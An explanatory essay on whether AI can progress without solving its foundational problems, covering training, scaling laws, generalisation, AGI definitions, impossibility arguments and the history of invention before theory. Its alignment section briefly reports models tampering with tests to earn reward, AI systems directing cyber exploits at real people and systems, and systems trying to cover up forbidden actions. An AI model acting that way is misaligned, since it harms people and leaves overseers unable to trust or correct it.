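# Whether AI will advance without solving its foundational problems

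## What does it mean for AI to advance without its foundations?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that take intelligence in people, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a journey. Since the 1950s, researchers have disagreed about how much theory they need before they build. Some have held that nobody can make a thinking machine without first working out what thinking is. Others expected engineers to succeed by trial and error and explain the results later, or perhaps never. Most recent progress has come by trial and error, and the people who build the most capable systems say they do not fully understand them.

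Here, a foundational problem is an open question about what intelligence is, why AI methods work, or how to make AI do what people intend. Answering one of these questions would not settle the others. Developers have been able to build working systems without answering any of them because of the way they make models.

### How developers make a model

The best-known AI systems today, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude, are large language models. Each is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a huge number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of any such system: the architecture (which operations, in which order), the data, a task that gives the network a score, and a rule for changing the weights.

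The first stage is pretraining. The weights start at random values, so the network's first guesses are noise. It then receives a stretch of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains how the program scores these guesses. If the network gave probability p to the token that really came next, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. That makes zero bits for a certainty, one bit for a probability of a half and three bits for an eighth. The average surprise over T tokens is the loss:

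ℓ(θ) = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ p_θ(x_t | x_<t)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, x_t for the token at position t, and x_<t for the tokens before it.

The rule for changing the weights is gradient descent. Calculus gives, for each weight, the amount by which the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with more text:

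θ_new = θ_old − η∇ℓ(θ_old)

The symbol ∇ℓ is the list of those slopes, and η sets the size of the step. The network learns grammar, chemistry and law to the extent that they help it predict text, although nothing in the procedure refers to them.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and further adjustments to the weights make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

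Nobody training a model needs to know what a particular weight does or to have a theory of reasoning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the many other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes him calling the result "grown more than designed". It also quotes his comparison to neuroscience: researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, but the whole is hard to explain clearly.

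### What developers can predict, and what they cannot

Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, on average, after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Developers usually measure it on text kept out of the training data. (Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, and log-perplexity is another name for the loss.) The loss is useful because it falls in a regular way. In plots from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, reproduced by the podcast CoRecursive, it falls as a power law in computation, data and parameters. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's error and its size, data and computation. Its simplest form is L = aC^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the computation, and a and b are constants found by experiment. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the loss by about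 11 per cent.

Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Kepler described the path of Mars without a theory of gravity. Similarly, a laboratory can use a scaling law to budget for a model without knowing why the curve has its shape.

The curve does not predict which abilities a model will have, though. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported a loss on its test data of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, lists as an open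 problem how to connect scaling laws to mechanisms that would explain when more data or computation changes what a model can do.

Pretraining loss also does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, which can be most of the progress. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss, and concludes that OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

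A scaling law describes the results of one training method, and developers can change the method. At METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Steady growth in computation along a fixed power law would not produce this acceleration. Either computation grew much faster or the methods improved, unless the acceleration is a measurement artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised that possibility, and OpenAI concedes that its test data is small.

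### What nobody has yet explained

The most technical of the foundational problems is explaining why trained networks work on new examples, an ability researchers call generalisation. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) points out that deep networks often have many more parameters than there are data points. Conventional statistics suggests that such networks should overfit, meaning that they should match the training examples closely and fail on anything else. A curve with twenty adjustable coefficients, for example, can pass exactly through ten points on a graph and swing wildly between them. Neural networks have the freedom to do the same, but often do not. Large language models typically train on more tokens than they have parameters, so the puzzle for them is slightly different. Researchers need to explain why learning to predict text should bring skill at problems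 that the text never contained.

Deep learning is hard to understand because the data, the architecture and the learning rule interact in complex ways. Simon and colleagues stress that an experimenter can record every weight and every update, so lack of access is not the obstacle. They are optimistic that a theory is on its way, and they credit existing theory with some practical help, such as in carrying settings over from small models to large ones. But they also report that developers found their training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, similarly describes deep learning as an experimental science whose theory lags behind. Developers therefore know a good deal about which methods work, but much less about why they work or when they will stop working.

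The question of what intelligence is has been open for longer. He (2026), in *tufazip*, presents several answers. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. François Chollet, also an AI researcher, defines it as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows into new skills. These two definitions can rank the same machines differently. Suppose one program plays a hundred games superbly after millions of practice rounds at each, and another plays them passably after ten. The first program would rank higher under Legg and Hutter's definition, and the second under Chollet's.

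The same uncertainty applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the field's most famous goal. Here the term means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, but *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition. It cites speculation, including from Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences of definition. One definition common in surveys of experts requires only that machines carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

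People can still agree on a test without agreeing on a theory. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard, divides human cognition into ten domains and adapts psychologists' test batteries to score machines on each. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with long-term memory an especially weak point. Those scores are more than a year old and are a poor guide to current models, but the method gives developers a target and a way to tell when they have reached it. The test does not address whether a machine that scored 100 per cent would be intelligent in some deeper sense.

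The remaining problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Developers must specify what they want, which is hard. For example, a model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Developers must also verify that the model has taken on the intended goals and not others that happened to produce the same behaviour during training. Pachocki sees the central difficulty as generalisation again, this time of values. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes him explaining that as machines become more capable, they end up in situations less and less like those in their training, and the values they were taught may not carry over.

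Opinions differ on how serious the problem is at present. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who writes as evhub (2025), judged most language models of late 2025 to be pretty well aligned and worried mainly about their successors. His colleague Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, listed incidents in which Claude and other systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team, which studies the inner workings of models, used to aim mainly for a full account of their mechanisms. Over the past year it has moved much of its effort to monitoring models and tracing the causes of bad behaviour, because this safety work could not wait for the full account.

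### What AI can do in December 2026

Systems built this way can already do a great deal. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering, operate computers, collaborate with people and each other, and carry out research projects. They have also begun to produce new mathematics. According to The AI Downside, OpenAI reported in September that its research agents did 3.1 days of work for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded in November that AI was already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected. Pachocki warns that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that it needs to surpass only enough human abilities, not all of them, to be very useful or very dangerous (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *An Alien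 Mind*).

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who expects AI to advance without its foundations may mean that capability can grow without understanding, so developers can keep making better systems while the questions above stay open. The record so far supports this, but it cannot show how far capability will grow.

A bolder claim about the end point is that someone will eventually solve any posed task that is possible, provided work on it continues. A posed task is a goal stated clearly enough that people can work on it and recognise success. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture extends this posed-task argument to all important basic capabilities that technology could provide. Evidence for or against the argument has to come largely from the history of other problems, because the outcome for AGI is not yet known.

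The last claim is that developers will keep building AI whether or not anyone solves its foundational problems. Its truth depends more on money, rivalry, law and conscience than on computer science.

Suppose a company wants a robot that can cook dinner in any kitchen. Its robots might improve every year through training on more video, though nobody can say why the training works, and then level off at the standard of a poor cook because the rest of the job needs an idea that no one ever finds (a conceptual gap). Capability would have grown without understanding, and the task would still be unsolved. Or the robots might stay useless for thirty years while the company kept paying for them, until somebody worked out how hands and eyes cooperate and a working cook followed within months. Development would never have stopped and the task would be solved, but the understanding had to come first.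 Or the training might work well from the start, but the company might shelve the robot because it could not verify that the robot would behave safely around a child.

The posed-task argument covers only tasks on which work continues. The shelved robot does not meet that condition, so it does not refute the argument. This is why the claim about conduct matters even to someone who cares only about whether AGI will arrive.

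Some AI developers accept that capability can outgrow understanding and want development to stop when it does. Pachocki has said OpenAI will withhold further scaling as needed. According to Kaplan's summary, he has also proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Such a rule would be unnecessary if developers could improve models only by understanding them better.

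## Why would a posed task eventually be solved?

The posed-task argument needs four premises:

1. The task is possible. No law of nature or mathematics rules it out.
2. The task is specified well enough for people to recognise success.
3. People keep working on it.
4. As they go on failing, their chance of success does not fade too fast.

If all four are true, someone will eventually succeed. The fourth is easy to overlook. A steady 1 per cent chance each year makes success almost certain over a thousand years, but a chance that starts at 1 per cent and halves every year adds up to only about 2 per cent, however long the work goes on.

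The thinkers best known for arguments of this kind presented them differently. Most relied on one premise and left the others unstated, so an objection that defeats one version may not apply to another.

### The main versions

In computing, the emphasis has mostly been on specifying the task precisely. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month, ten-person study based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They thought the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to imitate the higher functions of the brain, but that the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

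The mathematician John von Neumann had already made a stronger claim. In *Probability Theory*, the physicist Jaynes (2003) recalls a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton in 1948, where someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann replied that if the questioner would specify precisely what a machine could not do, "I can always make a machine which will do just that". Jaynes concluded that the only real limit on building thinking machines is our ignorance of what thinking consists of. Someone who accepts this view should expect people to be able to build a thinking machine once they have solved the foundational problem of what thinking is, but not before.

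Von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture from the same year, contains the mathematics behind the reply. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had studied networks of idealised nerve cells. A cell fires if at least one or two of its excitatory inputs, depending on the type of cell, are active at once and none of its inhibitory inputs is. A cell that needs two active inputs computes AND, a cell that needs one computes OR, and an inhibitory input supplies NOT. McCulloch and Pitts proved that a finite network of these cells can carry out any behaviour that someone can define completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. A behaviour can therefore be impossible for such a network in principle only if nobody can fully describe it.

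Hilbert (1900), in *Mathematical Problems*, told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris that every definite mathematical problem must have an exact settlement, either an answer or a proof that no answer of the desired kind exists. He said mathematicians can reach this settlement in a finite number of logical steps, and that "in mathematics there is no ignorabimus" ("we shall not know"). He admitted that nobody had proved this and called it a conviction that every mathematician shares.

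The physicist David Deutsch makes a similar claim about the physical world. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that any physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge, because if no law prevents it, the only thing missing is knowledge of how to do it. Deutsch's *Constructor Theory* (2012) proposes to rewrite physics as a list of which transformations are possible and which are not. In that theory, calling a task possible rules out every insurmountable obstacle, including any from undiscovered laws.

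Deutsch does not go on to predict that people will succeed. Optimism, writes Deutsch, in *The Principle of Optimism*, is in the first instance "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success": when people fail, it is because they did not know enough in time. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he adds that unlimited horizons do not guarantee that we will get anywhere, or that decline will not start tomorrow. (He also thinks that AGI needs a breakthrough in philosophy.)

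The prediction comes from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which states the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture explicitly requires continued effort and covers only capabilities that are possible. Its remaining claim is that, under these conditions, such capabilities do not stay out of reach forever.

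### What the human brain proves

The usual evidence that AGI is possible is the human brain. Jaynes cites it in reply to people who argue from theorems about the limits of logic and computation that no machine could think. The brain is a physical object that thinks, so no law of nature forbids physical objects from thinking. Few ambitious projects start with evidence this good; people who tried to build perpetual motion machines, for example, had never seen one.

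Deutsch argues in Patel's interview that a digital computer could do what the brain does, which the brain's existence alone does not show. Any part of the brain affects the rest only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could therefore replace that part, and the resulting brain would be indistinguishable from the original. The argument depends on the principle that a computer capable of simulating any physical system is physically possible, which *Constructor Theory* treats as a law of physics.

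Deutsch concedes that the only way to prove that a brain simulation is possible is to make one or produce a design that provably works. But he thinks that people who call it impossible should explain what would prevent it. He argues that merely suspecting there might be some limit is not enough, because one can suspect anything. For example, he could suspect that a robot had replaced his interviewer a minute earlier.

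Evolution produced brains over an immense time and without understanding them. The brain is therefore only weak evidence that people can find their own way to the same result in any amount of time they are likely to have. That claim belongs to the fourth premise.

### Definite tasks that turned out to be impossible

A task can be perfectly specified and still be impossible. Since antiquity, people had tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle in a finite number of steps, using only a straightedge and compass. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs sides of length √π. Starting from a length of 1, a straightedge and compass can produce only the lengths obtained by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any polynomial equation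 with whole-number coefficients, which means that these operations can't produce √π and the task is impossible.

Hilbert knew of this result and considered it a fully satisfactory solution, though in a different sense from the one originally intended. The tenth problem on his own list was resolved in the same way. It called for a procedure to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. (The equation x² − 2y² = 1 has one, with x = 3 and y = 2, while x² = 2 has none.) In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no such procedure can exist. The reference article *Hilbert's problems* lists the tenth among the problems whose resolution mathematicians accept.

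His first problem is harder to reconcile with his conviction. The problem is whether there is a size of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute that such a size exists, and mathematicians still disagree about whether this settles the matter. So even in mathematics, a definite question can end with neither an answer nor an agreed proof that no answer exists.

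Hilbert's version is less comforting to engineers than to mathematicians, because someone who wants a thinking machine will not be satisfied with a proof that nobody can build one. But the proof may have other uses. Hilbert recalls that after the search for perpetual motion failed, scientists asked what relations must hold between the forces of nature if such a machine is impossible. That question led them to the law of the conservation of energy, a foundational result that came out of the failed search.

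### Arguments that human-level AI is impossible

Some critics believe that AGI, like squaring the circle, is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue this in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, although they accept that the mind is wholly material. They reason that a computer can only run algorithms, that an algorithm implements a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a human being in an open environment. People and their surroundings are complex systems, which evolve, constantly exchange energy and never settle into a fixed set of possible states.

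The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a gamble that is not ergodic. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the time loses the equivalent of about 5 per cent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.949. If everyone starts with £100 and plays a hundred rounds, the average holding should be about £13,000, while the typical player has about 50 pence.

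Training a machine learning model reduces its average error on past examples, but that average reliably predicts later performance only if the later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never meets this condition, so even excellent results in training and testing don't guarantee anything about later performance.

They also reply to an argument from physics, similar to Deutsch's, that the brain is a finite physical system and a universal quantum computer can simulate any such system, so it can simulate a brain. They object that the principle about simulation is a conjecture. Even if it is true, they say, the programmer would need the equations and exact starting state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the environment acting on them, and nobody can measure all that. Finally, they argue that a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce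 only one history and would not predict an open world.

The point about measurement is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. But those who make the last objection concede a great deal, because if a machine responded to its surroundings as one particular person would, it could already do every cognitive task that person can. AGI does not have to forecast an open world better than people do, and people also learn from a past that differs from the future, with no guarantee of being right.

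That leaves the claim that a machine needs an adequate model of human beings to match their abilities. Developers do not start from such a model when they train a network. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models capture parts of human ability, and that they are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output. They resist the conclusion that these parts are adding up to general ability by criticising the tests. For example, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that they had seen them in training. These are good reasons to distrust a benchmark score, but they do not explain how models produce new mathematics, because no answer existed for the models to have seen.

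Other critics accept that human-like AI is possible in principle but argue that finding it would take too much computation. Guerzhoy (2024) recounts in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that making such a system by learning from data is intractable. This means the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can sample situations paired with how people behave in them. The engineer must find a program, within a fixed length limit, that picks a fitting behaviour noticeably more often than chance.

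Their proof is a reduction. It tries to show that a fast method for this task would also give a fast method for another task already known to be intractable. That second task is to tell which of two cases holds for a set of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. According to the proof, if Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could tell the cases apart by feeding it the labelled strings and checking whether the program it found did better than chance.

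Guerzhoy argues that the proof is mistaken because it supplies Dr Ingenia's method with arbitrary data, when the method only has to work on human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured (a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for example), and a method could exploit that structure while failing on data that lack it. The proof establishes only that no method can efficiently learn everything that a short program could compute, which computer scientists already knew. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

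To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method good at some kinds of data and bad at others. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is easy to learn, since nobody has proved that either. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

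I would not call the possibility of AGI proved, in other words, but neither of these arguments gives much reason to give it up.

### Is general intelligence a definite task?

Von Neumann saw a difficulty in his own premise about specification. It is easy to describe how a machine might recognise triangles with straight sides. But the description grows as one adds triangles with curved sides, gaps in their outlines, or only shading to mark them, and it remains unclear what else should count as a triangle. Recognising triangles is also only a tiny part of our ability to see that one shape is like another. Von Neumann suspected that a full description of that ability would be impractically long, and that the simplest one might be the wiring diagram of the visual brain.

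He therefore expected engineers to need a new theory before they could build machines much more complex than those of 1948, let alone anything comparable to the human nervous system. He was too pessimistic, because developers got round the problem by supplying examples instead of descriptions. A trained network can recognise a badly drawn triangle without being given a definition of one, and its weights may be the shortest description anyone has of that skill, like the wiring diagram he had in mind.

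The Dartmouth proposal contains a less demanding standard than its conjecture about precise description. McCarthy and colleagues call a problem well defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. One could then, in principle, try every possible answer in turn, though they note that this is inefficient. The posed-task argument needs only a standard of this kind, which lets people recognise a solution without knowing in advance how it will work.

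AGI is a definite task only under some definitions. Passing a battery of tests in ten areas of cognition is a definite task, and doing most human jobs as well as a typical worker is a looser one, but "be intelligent" is too vague. The fourth and twenty-third problems on Hilbert's list are also too vague ever to count as solved, according to *Hilbert's problems*. The posed-task argument therefore has to be applied to each definition separately, and success under one would not establish success under the others.

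A sharper definition also carries a risk. Landgrebe and Smith invoke Goodhart's law, which in its familiar form holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Developers could build a system that passes the battery of tests but is good only at such tests. The argument would then be correct about the posed task, but the people who posed it would still not have what they wanted.

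### How Bostrom's conjecture could be false

Bostrom points out that his conjecture is not true by definition and describes two ways it could fail. Some capability might be consistent with physical law and the available materials but too difficult to develop even with endless effort. A conceptual gap that nobody ever closed would have this effect. Alternatively, a capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues.

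He argues that neglect may not be permanent, because people may reach the neglected capability indirectly, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Suppose every laboratory ignored a promising training method for fifty years because it needed too much computation. By then, a student might be able to try it in an afternoon. General progress could also make a very difficult problem easier, but not necessarily easy enough, since faster computers and better instruments may not supply a missing idea.

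Bostrom's conjecture also requires science and technology in general to continue, whereas the posed-task argument requires work on the task itself. If governments stopped AI research but left other research alone, the posed-task argument would no longer apply to AGI, but Bostrom's conjecture would still imply that somebody eventually obtains it.

Bostrom restricts his claim to important basic capabilities, whereas EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* extends it to all the technological capabilities that physics allows. The broader claim would include every possible device, however pointless or ruinously expensive. Bostrom is also open to a weaker view, on which people eventually obtain most of the important capabilities and the task is to work out the exceptions. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it.

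### Do people pose only the tasks they can solve?

Karl Marx argued in *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859) that mankind "inevitably sets itself only such tasks as it is able to solve", because a problem arises only when the material conditions for solving it already exist or are forming. He was writing about how one economic order replaces another, but the idea carries over to technology. People began trying to make aircraft quieter only once aircraft existed, for example. If people take up problems mainly when the means of solving them are nearly at hand, they will solve a large share of the problems they take up, and persistence will explain less of their success than it seems to.

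Not every posed task is eventually solved. People tried to square the circle and to build perpetual motion machines, and they could do neither. If these don't count as genuine tasks because they can't be solved, then solubility is part of the definition of "task", and nobody can tell whether AGI is a task until someone has achieved it.

*Deutsch's Law* (Deutsch, 2004) has a similar difficulty. It states that every interesting problem is soluble, with the corollary that inherently insoluble problems are inherently boring. Deutsch insists that what is interesting is, in the long run, an objective fact and not a matter of taste. But unless we can establish independently whether a problem is interesting, we cannot use the law to decide in advance whether it is soluble. Squaring the circle, for example, fascinated mathematicians for more than two thousand years before it was proved impossible.

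Marx's idea is more plausible in a weaker form: when people seriously take up a task, that is some evidence that the means of solving it are forming. The Dartmouth group did pose its problem soon after electronic computers appeared. But people could have wished for a thinking machine in any century, because they had an example of intelligence in front of them long before they had any means of building one. The wish alone is therefore poor evidence, and the computers and what programs have since done on them are better.

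None of these versions gives a date. All four premises of the posed-task argument could be true whether AGI arrives next year or in two thousand years. Bostrom observes that it may be hard to predict where a traveller will be after one hour, even when we can predict that she will have arrived after five. But that prediction depends on knowing roughly how long the journey is, and nobody knows this for AGI. Hilbert promised a finite number of steps, but that number can be as large as you like. The Dartmouth proposal did include a timetable. McCarthy and colleagues thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of their problems in a single summer, but they offered this as an opinion, and it does not follow from their conjecture.

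## Have engineers usually built things before understanding them?

Engineers have often built things that nobody could explain. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, more than a century before anyone worked out a science of heat and work. But the builders of the atomic bomb had to understand the physics first. If AGI is like the steam engine, developers could reach it without solving the foundational problems, but if it is more like the bomb, they will have to solve some of them first.

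### Inventions that came before their theory

Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so the pressure of the outside air drove the piston down, and a beam passed the movement on to a pump. At best, about 1 per cent of the heat from the coal became useful work. Newcomen had no way of knowing how much room this left for improvement. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which an engine works. In modern notation:

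maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

Both temperatures are in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C (373 K) and cooling water at 30°C (303 K), no engine can turn more than 1 − 303/373, or about 19 per cent, of the heat into work. By the 1850s physicists had developed Carnot's result into thermodynamics, the general theory of heat and work.

Newcomen did have some science to draw on, though. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) points out that the early engine builders relied on two fairly recent discoveries: that the atmosphere exerts pressure, and that steam is evaporated water, which leaves a vacuum when it condenses. It would have been hard to think of the engine without knowing these facts.

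Vaccination began decades before Louis Pasteur, Robert Koch and others established, between the 1860s and the 1880s, that germs cause infectious diseases. The English doctor Edward Jenner knew of a belief among country people that milkmaids who had caught cowpox, a mild disease, did not catch smallpox. In 1796 he infected a boy with cowpox and later exposed him to smallpox, and the boy stayed well.

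The dentist William Morton demonstrated ether to surgeons in Boston in 1846, and anaesthesia still has no complete theory. Researchers have since identified molecules in nerve cells that anaesthetics act on, but they disagree about how this produces unconsciousness. The chemist Humphry Davy had suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in operations, but hardly anyone followed this up for decades. Mokyr groups anaesthesia with wheelbarrows, spectacles and barbed wire, as things people could have made long before they thought of making them. In the terms of the posed-task argument, the task was possible without a theory, but hardly anyone was working on it.

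### Inventions that had to wait for theory

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that uranium nuclei were splitting, and calculated how much energy each split releases. Physicists soon found that each split releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If each split causes k further splits on average, the nth generation contains kⁿ splits. With k = 2, the eightieth generation contains about 10²⁴ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The reaction reaches that generation in about a millionth of a second. If k is less than 1, the reaction dies out.

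Without this theory, nobody would have had a reason to spend a fortune separating one rare form of uranium from another. The physicists came to trust their calculations so much that the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima in 1945 without having tested the design in a full explosion. (It had tested the other design, which used plutonium.)

The path from theory to the transistor, an electronic switch and amplifier made from a solid, was less direct. Around 1930 physicists used quantum mechanics to explain how electrons move through crystals. William Shockley, at Bell Laboratories, used this theory to design an amplifier in 1945, but it did not work. His colleague John Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped at the surface were preventing it from working. While investigating this, Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first working transistor in December 1947, which worked differently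 from Shockley's design. They needed the theory to know what to try and to explain the failure, but they still had to experiment.

The gap between theory and working device was longest for lasers. Albert Einstein showed in 1917 that light of the right frequency can make an energised atom give off more light of exactly the same kind. Ordinarily, most atoms are in their low-energy state and absorb the light instead, so a laser has to keep more atoms energised than not. Charles Townes and colleagues achieved this with microwaves in 1954, and Theodore Maiman did it with visible light in 1960, using ruby, a material other physicists had dismissed as unsuitable.

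| Invention | First success | Theory that explains it | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 | Thermodynamics, 1824 to 1850s | Practice, by over a century |
| Canned food | 1795 | Germ theory, 1860s to 1880s | Practice, by about 70 years |
| Vaccination | 1796 | Germ theory, 1860s to 1880s | Practice, by about 70 years |
| Ether anaesthesia | 1846 | Incomplete | Practice, by 180 years so far |
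| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Nuclear fission, 1938 to 1939 | Theory, by about 6 years |
| Transistor | 1947 | Quantum theory of solids, about 1930 | Theory, by about 17 years |
| Laser | 1960 | Stimulated emission, 1917 | Theory, by 43 years |

### What made the difference

People could come across the effects of steam, cowpox and ether in ordinary life. Anyone could see steam lift the lid of a pot, and people inhaled ether for fun before surgeons used it. But nobody came across exploding uranium or a gemstone producing a laser beam this way, because both happen only under conditions that people would have had no reason to arrange without a theory.

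Trial and error also works better when a poor version works a little. A leaky steam engine still pumps some water, so a builder can compare two engines, keep the better one and try again. Neural networks are similar, because a slightly better one has a slightly lower loss. By contrast, a piece of uranium just below the critical size does not make a small bomb. An experimenter working by trial and error would see no sign of getting closer to a bomb, and each trial would be enormously expensive.

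Even the bomb's designers had only part of the theory. Physicists did not have a satisfactory account of the force that holds nuclei together until the 1970s, but the designers could measure how readily neutrons split uranium, which was enough to build the bomb. "Theory first" and "practice first" therefore describe how much people knew beforehand, and neither means that they knew everything or nothing. Each invention required enough knowledge to get a first version working, which ranged from a country belief about milkmaids for the smallpox vaccine to quantum mechanics for some later inventions.

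### Two attempts to measure the debt to science

A few famous cases cannot show how often engineers build things before understanding them. In the 1960s, two US government agencies sponsored studies of how much science contributes to new technology, with opposite results.

The Defense Department conducted the first study, and its Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering issued the final report, *Project Hindsight* (1969). Teams of specialists examined 20 recent military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo and a cargo aircraft. They compared each system with an older one that did roughly the same job, and looked for new ideas that made the newer one better or cheaper. They traced each idea to the people who had conceived and first tested it, and counted that work as one event. The teams documented 710 events.

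Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 summary in *Science*, reported that improvements over an older system came from many innovations working together. Only about 10 per cent of these existed when engineers designed the older system. The paper classified 91 per cent of its 710 events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Undirected science, done to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, accounted for 0.3 per cent, or about two events.

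*Management Factors Affecting Research and Exploratory Development* (Bastress, Bovarnick et al., 1965) describes how modest innovations add up. For example, a new guidance system let the Mark 46 torpedo search quickly, but this was useful only because the torpedo was fast. Its speed came from a new fuel and a new motor, which in turn called for a quieter propeller and better signal processing. Among several hundred ideas behind six weapon systems, Bastress and colleagues considered only two to be major breakthroughs: the transistor and a high-temperature shock tube that led to advances in the study of fast-moving gases.

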